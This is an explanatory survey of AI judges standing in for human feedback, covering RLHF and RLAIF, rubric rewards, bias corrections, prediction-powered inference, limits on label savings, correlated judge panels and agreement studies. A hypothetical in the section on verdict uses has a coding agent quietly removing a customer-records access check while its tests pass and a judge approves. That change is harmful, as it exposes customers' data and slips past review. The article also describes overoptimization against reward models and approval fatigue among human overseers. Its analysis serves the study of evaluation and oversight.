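# AI judges as stand-ins for human feedback, and what human review can guarantee

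## Human feedback, AI judges and human review: the basic concepts

An AI judge, or proxy judge, is an automated evaluator whose verdict is used in place of a person's. Most today are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. They follow written instructions to score an answer or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and described three formats: comparing two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading against a reference solution. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses in scoring, ranking and selection.

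In human review, which is older than AI judging, a person checks a system's output before it takes effect or watches the system while it runs. AI judges and human reviewers are both imperfect measures of what people would want if they had time to think about it.

### Why human feedback is scarce

Human judgments are expensive and slow to collect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of a single human preference label at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a strong AI model. Its example of a small contract costs about $500,000. Buyers have to book specialists in mathematics or programming weeks ahead. A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches, and teams discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

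Models now write long chains of reasoning and act over many steps. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that each added step makes direct human evaluation more expensive. A bigger budget would not fully solve the problem, because evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find the errors when a task reaches or exceeds expert difficulty.

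*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers and a survey of 2,590 at a large software company where AI tools write code much faster than people can review it. The median respondent already spent six to ten hours a week reviewing other people's code. Developers who used AI to help with review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may be the most likely to use AI, but it doesn't support the idea that adding an AI judge clears the backlog.

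### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) started as a way to do a lot of training with a little human judgment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players by having people compare pairs of short clips of behavior. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviors.

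The standard version for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs yielded 36 pairwise comparisons.

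On those comparisons the researchers fitted a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a number r(x, y). The fitting rests on one assumption about how scores relate to choices:

P(person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

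In the last step the policy, meaning the model in training, wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize was

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the current policy and π₀ the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point, and β sets its strength. Its purpose is to limit overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

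No person reads the outputs in that last step, so RLHF already relies on a proxy judge trained on human judgments. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the preferences of a specific group, mainly the contractors and the researchers instructing them. Those contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments were in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other contractors with 69.6% accuracy.

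### Learning from AI comparisons

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the same procedure but has an AI model do the comparing instead of people. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in *Constitutional AI*, which aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The "constitution" was a list of written principles, 16 for each stage of the method.

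In the first stage, the researchers gave a helpful but unguarded model a prompt meant to draw out harmful content, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi. They then had the model criticize its own answer under a randomly drawn principle and rewrite it, four times. Finally, they trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

That model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model received the prompt, both answers labeled (A) and (B), and one principle, such as choosing the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model assigned to each letter and used these probabilities as soft preference labels. Keeping a split of 0.8 to 0.2, for example, worked much better than rounding it to 1 and 0. They then trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on these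 labels and ran reinforcement learning against it, as in RLHF.

People were still involved, however. The preference model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, so roughly 43% of its data came from people. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call an ad hoc way, and crowdworkers judged the results.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, describes the substitution as replacing P_human(y₁ preferred to y₂) with P_AI(y₁ preferred to y₂). The important questions are then how closely the two probabilities match and how the mismatch affects the model trained on the AI's preferences.

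AI feedback can also be used without training a reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct version in which an LLM rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the LLM gives each one, then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, if the LLM gives 60% probability to an 8 and 40% to a 7, the score before rescaling is 7.6. This method avoids a problem with ordinary reward models, which become less accurate as the policy changes because they were trained on the early policy's outputs.

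### Rubrics and judges that reason

Asking which answer is better leaves the standard implicit. Much current work spells it out in a rubric, a list of criteria, often weighted. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

r(x, y) = Σ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where cₖ is a criterion, s the judge's score on it and wₖ its weight. On their account a constitution and a rubric are the same kind of object. A constitution applies to every prompt, while a rubric can fit a single one. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts. One hard rule requires exactly five distinct artifacts. A softer principle asks for language that stimulates curiosity, which leaves the judge a good deal more room.

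In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, an LLM judge scores each criterion in a rubric from 0 to 4. The reward from the rubric is the weighted mean of these scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A report that scored 4, 2 and 0 on criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2 would earn (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.65.

AI judges are also much cheaper than people. In a training run in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge scored 12,800 answers for about $12 in total. The run took 50 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, and each prompt had about seven expert-curated criteria. At a dollar per answer, human judges would have cost about a thousand times as much.

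The other change is that judges now commonly write out an assessment before giving a verdict, whereas earlier ones often produced only a letter. Yang and colleagues describe several reward models trained to do this. Constitutional AI had already used the idea, but when its feedback model reasoned before answering, it nearly always gave its answer a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues had to restrict the probabilities to between 40% and 60% to keep the policy from learning extreme responses.

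Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and offers the rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" while AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". Random errors partly cancel out across many labelers. But if an AI judge consistently favors long answers, collecting more of its labels does not reduce that bias.

### What a judge's verdict is for

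The same verdict can be used to measure a finished model, to supply the training signal, or to approve or block an action. How much a mistake matters depends heavily on how the verdict is used.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to speed up a slow web page. Its change makes the page faster but also removes the check that stops customers from seeing each other's records. The explanation reads well, the tests pass, and the judge marks the change as good.

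If the change is one of 500 pass-or-fail items in an evaluation, the mistake moves the model's score by 0.2 percentage points. It doesn't leak anyone's records, and anyone who doubts the result can regrade the item. But if a judge's mistakes favor one model over a rival, the ranking can be wrong.

In training, the judge's verdict is used as the reward. When the judge rewards a change, the update makes similar changes slightly more likely. The policy then produces more of them, and the judge rewards those too, so a rare mistake can become common.

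When the judge decides which changes go to the live site, one wrong approval is enough to let customers read each other's records. Blocking a good change also causes problems here, since it delays work and somebody has to sort it out.

AI judges already do this third job. Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized company where an order to double output with AI led to AI review largely replacing human review. They also quote an instruction from the software company StrongDM that people must not review code. By contrast, guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the software security organization OWASP require a human to review every change.

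### What the human in the loop is for

"Human in the loop" is just as loose a term. Strictly, it means a design in which a person must review or approve an output before it takes effect, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three traditions that give the person different roles. In machine learning, the person labels data. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorizes a single consequential action. In aviation, the person monitors a system over time and steps in before it does harm.

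Labeling, approving and monitoring are different kinds of work. A labeler compares outputs, and one careless label among thousands has little effect. An approver faces a single decision when an agent stops to ask permission, often in the middle of another task. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention, which is called approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Someone monitoring an agent has to follow its plans, tool calls and intermediate results, which the agent generates faster than anyone can meaningfully review.

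One person may hold all these roles without noticing. A user who approves an agent's actions is also supposed to be watching it, and developers can use those approvals as training data. If the user approves a bad action without reading it, the action can go ahead, and training on that approval can teach a later model that the action was fine.

### Counting errors

Comparing judges and reviewers requires a common set of measures. The invented counts below describe a judge that screens 1,000 proposed actions. Of these, 100 are bad according to the gold label, which is the verdict a study treats as correct.

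| | Judge blocks | Judge approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good actions | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions the judge stops, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, here 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of good actions it stops, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Because good actions are much more common than bad ones, even this low rate means that 45 of the judge's 125 blocks, more than a third, are mistakes.

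Agreement is the share of cases in which two verdicts match. Lee and colleagues compute it for preferences by counting how often the AI and the human favor the same answer. In the table it is (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that approved everything would agree with the gold label 90% of the time while catching none of the cases it should reject.

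Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge blocked the same number of actions at random, it would agree with the gold label 80% of the time. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.68. For the judge that approves everything, kappa is 0.

We need the same table for human reviewers, because a judge's 20 misses should be compared with those of the person who would otherwise do the work. That may be a contractor working through a queue, or a user on the fortieth approval request of the day. The gold labels need scrutiny too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a judge that matched one of them 73% of the time could be as good as a second contractor, or could share the first one's blind spots. The agreement rate alone isn't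 enough to tell which. Whether an AI judge is good enough to replace human feedback therefore depends on which human it is compared with and what job that human is doing.

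## How many human labels an AI judge can save, according to statistics

When an AI judge grades a model, the result is usually the share of answers the judge passed. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove the judge's bias from that number. A small set of human labels can correct for this bias, but there are statistical limits on how small the set can be.

### How judge errors distort a success rate

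Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of bad ones (its specificity). Specificity is the same as the catch rate above, and sensitivity is 100% minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose a weak model gets 20% of its answers right. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are good and 800 are bad. The judge passes 180 of the good answers and 160 of the bad ones, 340 in total, so the model's reported success rate is 34%. If a strong model gets 90% right, the judge passes 810 of the 900 good answers and 20 of the 100 bad ones, for a reported rate of 83%.

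The same judge scores the weak model too high and the strong one too low. At a true rate of two-thirds, the two kinds of error cancel. The judge also understates the differences between models. The real gap of 70 percentage points shrinks to 49, and a real improvement of 5 points would show up as 3.5.

In general,

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

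true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the weak model this is (0.34 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.7, or 20%. For the strong one it is 0.63 / 0.7, or 90%.

The correction fixes the rate but doesn't change any individual verdict. The judge has still passed 160 bad answers, and nobody knows which ones. So the correction is useful for measuring a model, but it doesn't help when a judge has to decide whether a particular action goes ahead, and it doesn't fix the reward each answer gets in training.

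### Estimating the judge's error rates

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity in advance, so people have to label a sample of answers, and the evaluator counts how often the judge was right on the good ones and on the bad ones. With only 50 bad answers in the sample, a judge whose true specificity is 80% could easily score 75%. The correction would then turn the weak model's 34% into (0.34 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.65, or about 14%, when the true figure is 20%. Dividing by a number smaller than 1 magnifies any error in the estimates, and that number shrinks as the judge gets closer to guessing.

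Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, built confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. They tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, but the 95% intervals were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

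The evaluator could also skip the judge and use the same labels to measure the success rate directly. With 200 random answers from the weak model, direct measurement gives a margin of about ±5.5 points. Using those 200 labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and then correcting the judge's verdicts, gives a less precise estimate, with a margin of about ±7.6 points even if the number of verdicts is unlimited.

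Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when the correction beats direct measurement. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favorable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

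The correction would save many more human labels if evaluators could estimate a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model. This works if the judge's error rates on good answers and on bad answers stay the same whichever model wrote them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how misleading the result can be when they don't. It compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind.

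The judge was much worse at grading Gemma than at grading Qwen. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Checking whether error rates carry over from one model to another requires human labels for each model, so the judge saves fewer labels than expected.

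### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the judge, and ignores what they reveal directly about the model. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. The judge scores a large set of answers. People label a small random sample, and the judge scores that sample too. The estimate is

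average judge score on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the labeled sample.

Suppose the judge passes 34% of 10,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200, people pass 19% and the judge passes 32.5%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is 13.5 points too high, so the estimate of the human pass rate for the 10,000 answers is 34 − 13.5 = 20.5%.

This estimate is right on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes, because the judge's bias cancels out. If H is the human score and J is the judge's score, the expected value is E[J] + E[H] − E[J] = E[H].

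The same sum in a different order makes it clearer what the judge contributes: 19 + (34 − 32.5) = 20.5. The human result of 19% is the starting point. The judge passed slightly fewer answers in the sample than in the large set, which suggests that the sample was a little worse than usual, and the estimate moves up to compensate. With a poor judge, this adjustment would mostly add noise. A later refinement therefore multiplies it by a weight λ:

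estimate = average H on the sample + λ × (average J on the large set − average J on the sample).

If the large set is so large that its average has no sampling error, the variance of this estimate with n human labels is

[Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n.

The best weight is λ = Cov(H, J) / Var(J). With this weight, the variance of the estimate is Var(H) × (1 − r²) / n, where r is the correlation between the human and judge scores. Human labels alone give Var(H) / n, so n labels combined with the judge's scores are as precise as n / (1 − r²) labels without them. At r = 0.7, the multiplier is 1 / (1 − 0.49), or 1.96, and the evaluator needs 49% fewer labels for the same precision. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, and 0.9 saves 81%.

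For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the saving depends on the model it is grading:

| True success rate | Rate from the judge alone | Agreement with people | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 82% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 49% |
| 90% | 83% | 89% | 31% |

The judge agrees with people most often on the strong model, where it saves the fewest labels. Most of that agreement comes from passing good answers. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 80 bad ones and 90 good ones, so more than half of its rejections are wrong. Like the earlier judge that approved everything, a judge that passed answers at random could still show high agreement, but it would save no labels.

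Evaluators often want to compare two systems, and the savings then depend on a different correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation, across items, between the difference in human scores for systems A and B and the same difference in the judge's scores. A judge's scores may track human scores for each system fairly well because they reflect how hard each text is to translate. If they give little indication of which system translated a given text better, the judge would save few labels in a comparison.

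Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used the method on Amazon shopping searches to estimate the share of relevant products among the top four results. With 30 human-labeled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 searches reduced it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labeled searches would give without the AI judge.

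Those judgments cost $946 and replaced human labels for about 18 more searches, or 72 individual results. At the dollar or more per label that Lambert gives, people might have labeled those results for less. But Divekar also found that the benefit levels off at about 100 judged searches per labeled one. Judging 3,000 searches gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per search.

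In a production test, 100 human labels and 8,400 judgments from an AI judge were enough to rank three versions of a search system. A live experiment with customers confirmed the ranking. The judge's scores alone couldn't separate the versions, because it scored all three too high.

Prediction-powered inference handles a bad judge better than the Rogan-Gladen correction does, because λ, the weight on the judge's labels, shrinks toward zero and the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels. On Fiedler's biology questions, it correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the lead at about 15 points, when the true lead was about 5. Fiedler advises evaluators to make weaker claims when a judge is this inaccurate, since switching to another formula may not fix the result.

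### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how many human labels any such method could save. They assumed pass-or-fail scores, a random sample of items with human labels, and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. They first proved that no unbiased method has a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight, unless it models how the scores depend on the individual prompt. Without such modeling, 1 / (1 − r²) is therefore a ceiling for all unbiased methods.

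They then proved that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it evaluates succeeds at its task. In that case, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For example, say a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a judge makes 50 mistakes in grading the answers. Both are 95% accurate. If the judge misses 25 of the wrong answers and rejects 25 good ones, half of its rejections are mistakes, and it saves only 22% of the labels. If all its mistakes are false alarms, it catches all 50 wrong answers but also rejects 50 good ones, and it saves 47%. If all its mistakes are misses, it passes every answer and saves no labels.

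The limit matters most for the newest models, because a laboratory with the best model has no stronger judge to use. Raw verdicts are also especially misleading for these models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks a better model's right answer as a mistake. Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers to a multiple-choice test and corrected some of the wrong ones to create imaginary models that were 5 and 10 points better. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the test, ranked the three models in reverse order.

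A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it judges can save more human labels. If it makes half as many, the maximum multiplier rises from two to four. In experiments on the same test, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers above two only when strong models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts helped somewhat, but not enough to raise the multiplier above two when the judged model was stronger.

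A weaker model can also be the better judge if checking an answer is much easier than producing it. This is often the case when the judge can compare the answer with a reference solution, but someone has to supply that solution. Training a specialized judge on plentiful data is another way to avoid the limit.

The theorem covers only methods that are right on average, so a method that accepts a little bias could in principle do better. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30%. These gains are useful, and were largest when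 there were few human labels, but they don't come close to removing the need for human labels.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Another way to improve on a single judge is to ask several and take a vote. If the judges made their mistakes independently, a large panel would be very reliable. Suppose instead that there are k judges, each with an error variance of v, and that the errors of any two have correlation c. The variance of their average error is

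v × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

A panel of m fully independent judges would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 2.3.

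Several studies in 2026 measured this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three language-inference datasets, where a typical task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. Kohli also used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models, each given two prompts, with leading commercial models. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that checked synthetic labels for e-commerce. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three language-inference datasets as Kohli.

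| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Kohli, sentence inference (MNLI) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and open-weight models mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
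| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li, Yu and Li | 32 | not comparable | 2.0 to 2.2 |

Better judges don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. Leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli found that asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on sentence inference from 0.39 to 0.46.

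The studies disagree on whether a panel is still worth using. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the MNLI items, and its best member on 71.8%. On another dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. *SynthAVE*'s panel beat all of its members. A panel's accuracy depends on how accurate its members are as well as on how many independent votes it is worth. Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel was worth more independent judges than their three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%. Finding the best single judge also takes human labels, so a panel may be sensible for someone who has none.

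A panel's verdict is less certain than its size suggests. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent judges, the figure would have been about 0.02%. In Hossain and colleagues' study, ten judges voted on samples of 100 answer pairs. For one type of question, counting the 1,000 votes in each sample as separate pieces of evidence produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% when each pair was counted once.

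More sophisticated ways of combining votes have had limited success. The stable methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges. Changing the panel's members looks somewhat more promising. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the models they removed had largely duplicated one another. However, they chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of the gain may not carry over to new items.

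People also share mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of them chose.

Li, Yu and Li measured how well the split of votes in a panel of AI judges matches the split among people, which matters when a question has no single right answer. Their 32 judges did about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 people drawn at random. On a separate set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 did about as well as 1.5 people. An evaluator can use a panel's average score in prediction-powered inference, like a single judge's score, but still needs human labels to correct the errors that the judges share.

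### Choosing the number of human reviews

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this theory into a planning rule. The evaluator first works out how many human labels the study would need without a judge. Call that number n*. For example, 200 labels measure a rate near 50% to within about ±7 points. If the judge scores N items in total, the number that people also have to label is

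n = N(1 − r²) / (N/n* − r²).

Suppose an estimate would need 200 human labels without a judge (n* = 200), and the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is 0.70 (r² = 0.70). If the judge scores 2,000 items (N = 2,000), 65 human labels give the same precision. If it scores only 400, 93 are needed. Scoring more items can't bring the number below n*(1 − r²), which is 60 here.

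The evaluator has to estimate r² from a pilot study, and a small pilot can overestimate it. If r² turned out to be 0.40 in this example, the 65 labels would give the same precision as about 106 human labels without the judge, far short of the planned 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low r² or checking a range of values.

It also helps to send a larger share of the human reviews to the kinds of item the judge handles badly. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where r² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The most efficient plan has people label 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in all. Spreading the reviews evenly would take about 101. The saving was at most 12.9% in the cases Kim tried.

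Safety evaluations often test whether a model's failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, calculate how often the judge would flag answers from a model exactly at that limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers. The judge would then flag 0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 13.5%, of that model's answers. To pass, a model has to be flagged less often than this, by a margin that covers the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

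That margin can be large when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 5%, 100 random human labels contain only about five failures from which to estimate the judge's catch rate. Feng and colleagues ran simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judged answers and a higher failure limit of 25%. All the practical methods were worse at recognizing safe models than a test given the exact error rates.

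Evaluators may also want to stop labeling as soon as the result is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a fixed sample size, and checking them after every label makes the evaluator more likely to stop on a fluke. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that allow for early stopping and uses the judge's verdicts to choose which items people check. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings in which earlier votes determine which two models people compare next.

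All these calculations assume that the labeled items are representative of the rest. Labels from January may not describe the judge's errors on questions that users ask in June. Random sampling protects against this only if the sample comes from the items the evaluator wants to measure. The Rogan-Gladen correction can still work if the share of good answers changes, but it fails if the judge's error rate on good or bad answers changes. Training a model against the judge can change those error rates by changing the kind of answers the model writes.

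They also assume that the human label is the right target. If reviewers pass answers that are confident but wrong, the correction pulls the estimate toward their mistake, and collecting more labels from the same reviewers only makes the wrong figure more precise. Kim points out that the reliability of human ratings is uncertain in many clinical settings. Dorner and colleagues note that the theory also applies to human judges, so an evaluator can treat crowdworkers as the judge and experts as the source of correct labels. If the crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' labels.

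## Studies of agreement between AI judges and people

Studies usually test an AI judge by having it rate the same outputs as people and counting how often the verdicts match. This agreement rate is hard to interpret alone, because people also disagree with one another. The more careful studies have at least two people rate each output and report how often people agree with each other alongside how often the judge agrees with them.

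### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

The best-known early test was MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, divided evenly across eight categories such as writing, math and roleplay. Six chatbots answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers two at a time. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

On the first round of questions, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a strong LLM agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, and that AI judging could become a standard for future benchmarks.

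Both figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. The researchers counted as a tie every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 still did as well as a second person, but the "over 80%" figure applies only to the clearer cases.

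Agreement also depended on how much the compared chatbots differed in quality, rising from about 70% for similar ones to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A benchmark with many unequal pairs therefore makes any judge look more reliable. Agreement will probably be closer to 70% when developers compare two versions of the same model.

When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 pointed out things they had missed or they deferred to a confident explanation.

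### When 80% agreement means little

Suppose a judge and a person each grade 100 answers as pass or fail. In both rows of this invented example they agree on 80 of them:

| | Both pass | Both fail | They differ | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each passes 90 answers | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | −0.11 |
| Each passes 50 answers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |

In the first row, the judge and the person each fail ten answers, but none of the same ones, so the judge is useless for finding bad answers. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, slightly more often than this judge and the person do.

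Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha also gives about −0.11 for the first row. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with more than two raters and with graded scales. On a graded scale, it can count 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. For scores and rankings, researchers often report a correlation instead, which doesn't measure whether the judge is too generous overall.

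### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest evaluation of 2026. It ran 21 models from nine providers as judges in March and April and collected about 541,000 verdicts. The models judged answers from three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where the label is a human preference; 350 items from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench.

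The table lists five of the judges to give an idea of the range. Position bias here is the win rate of the favored position (first or second) minus 50%, measured when the judge saw every pair in both orders. The last column is the share of JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the order was reversed.

| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement without ties | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | Position bias (points) | Verdicts that flip |
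|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 3.8 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.4 | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 8.3 | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 5.7 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.2 | 37% |

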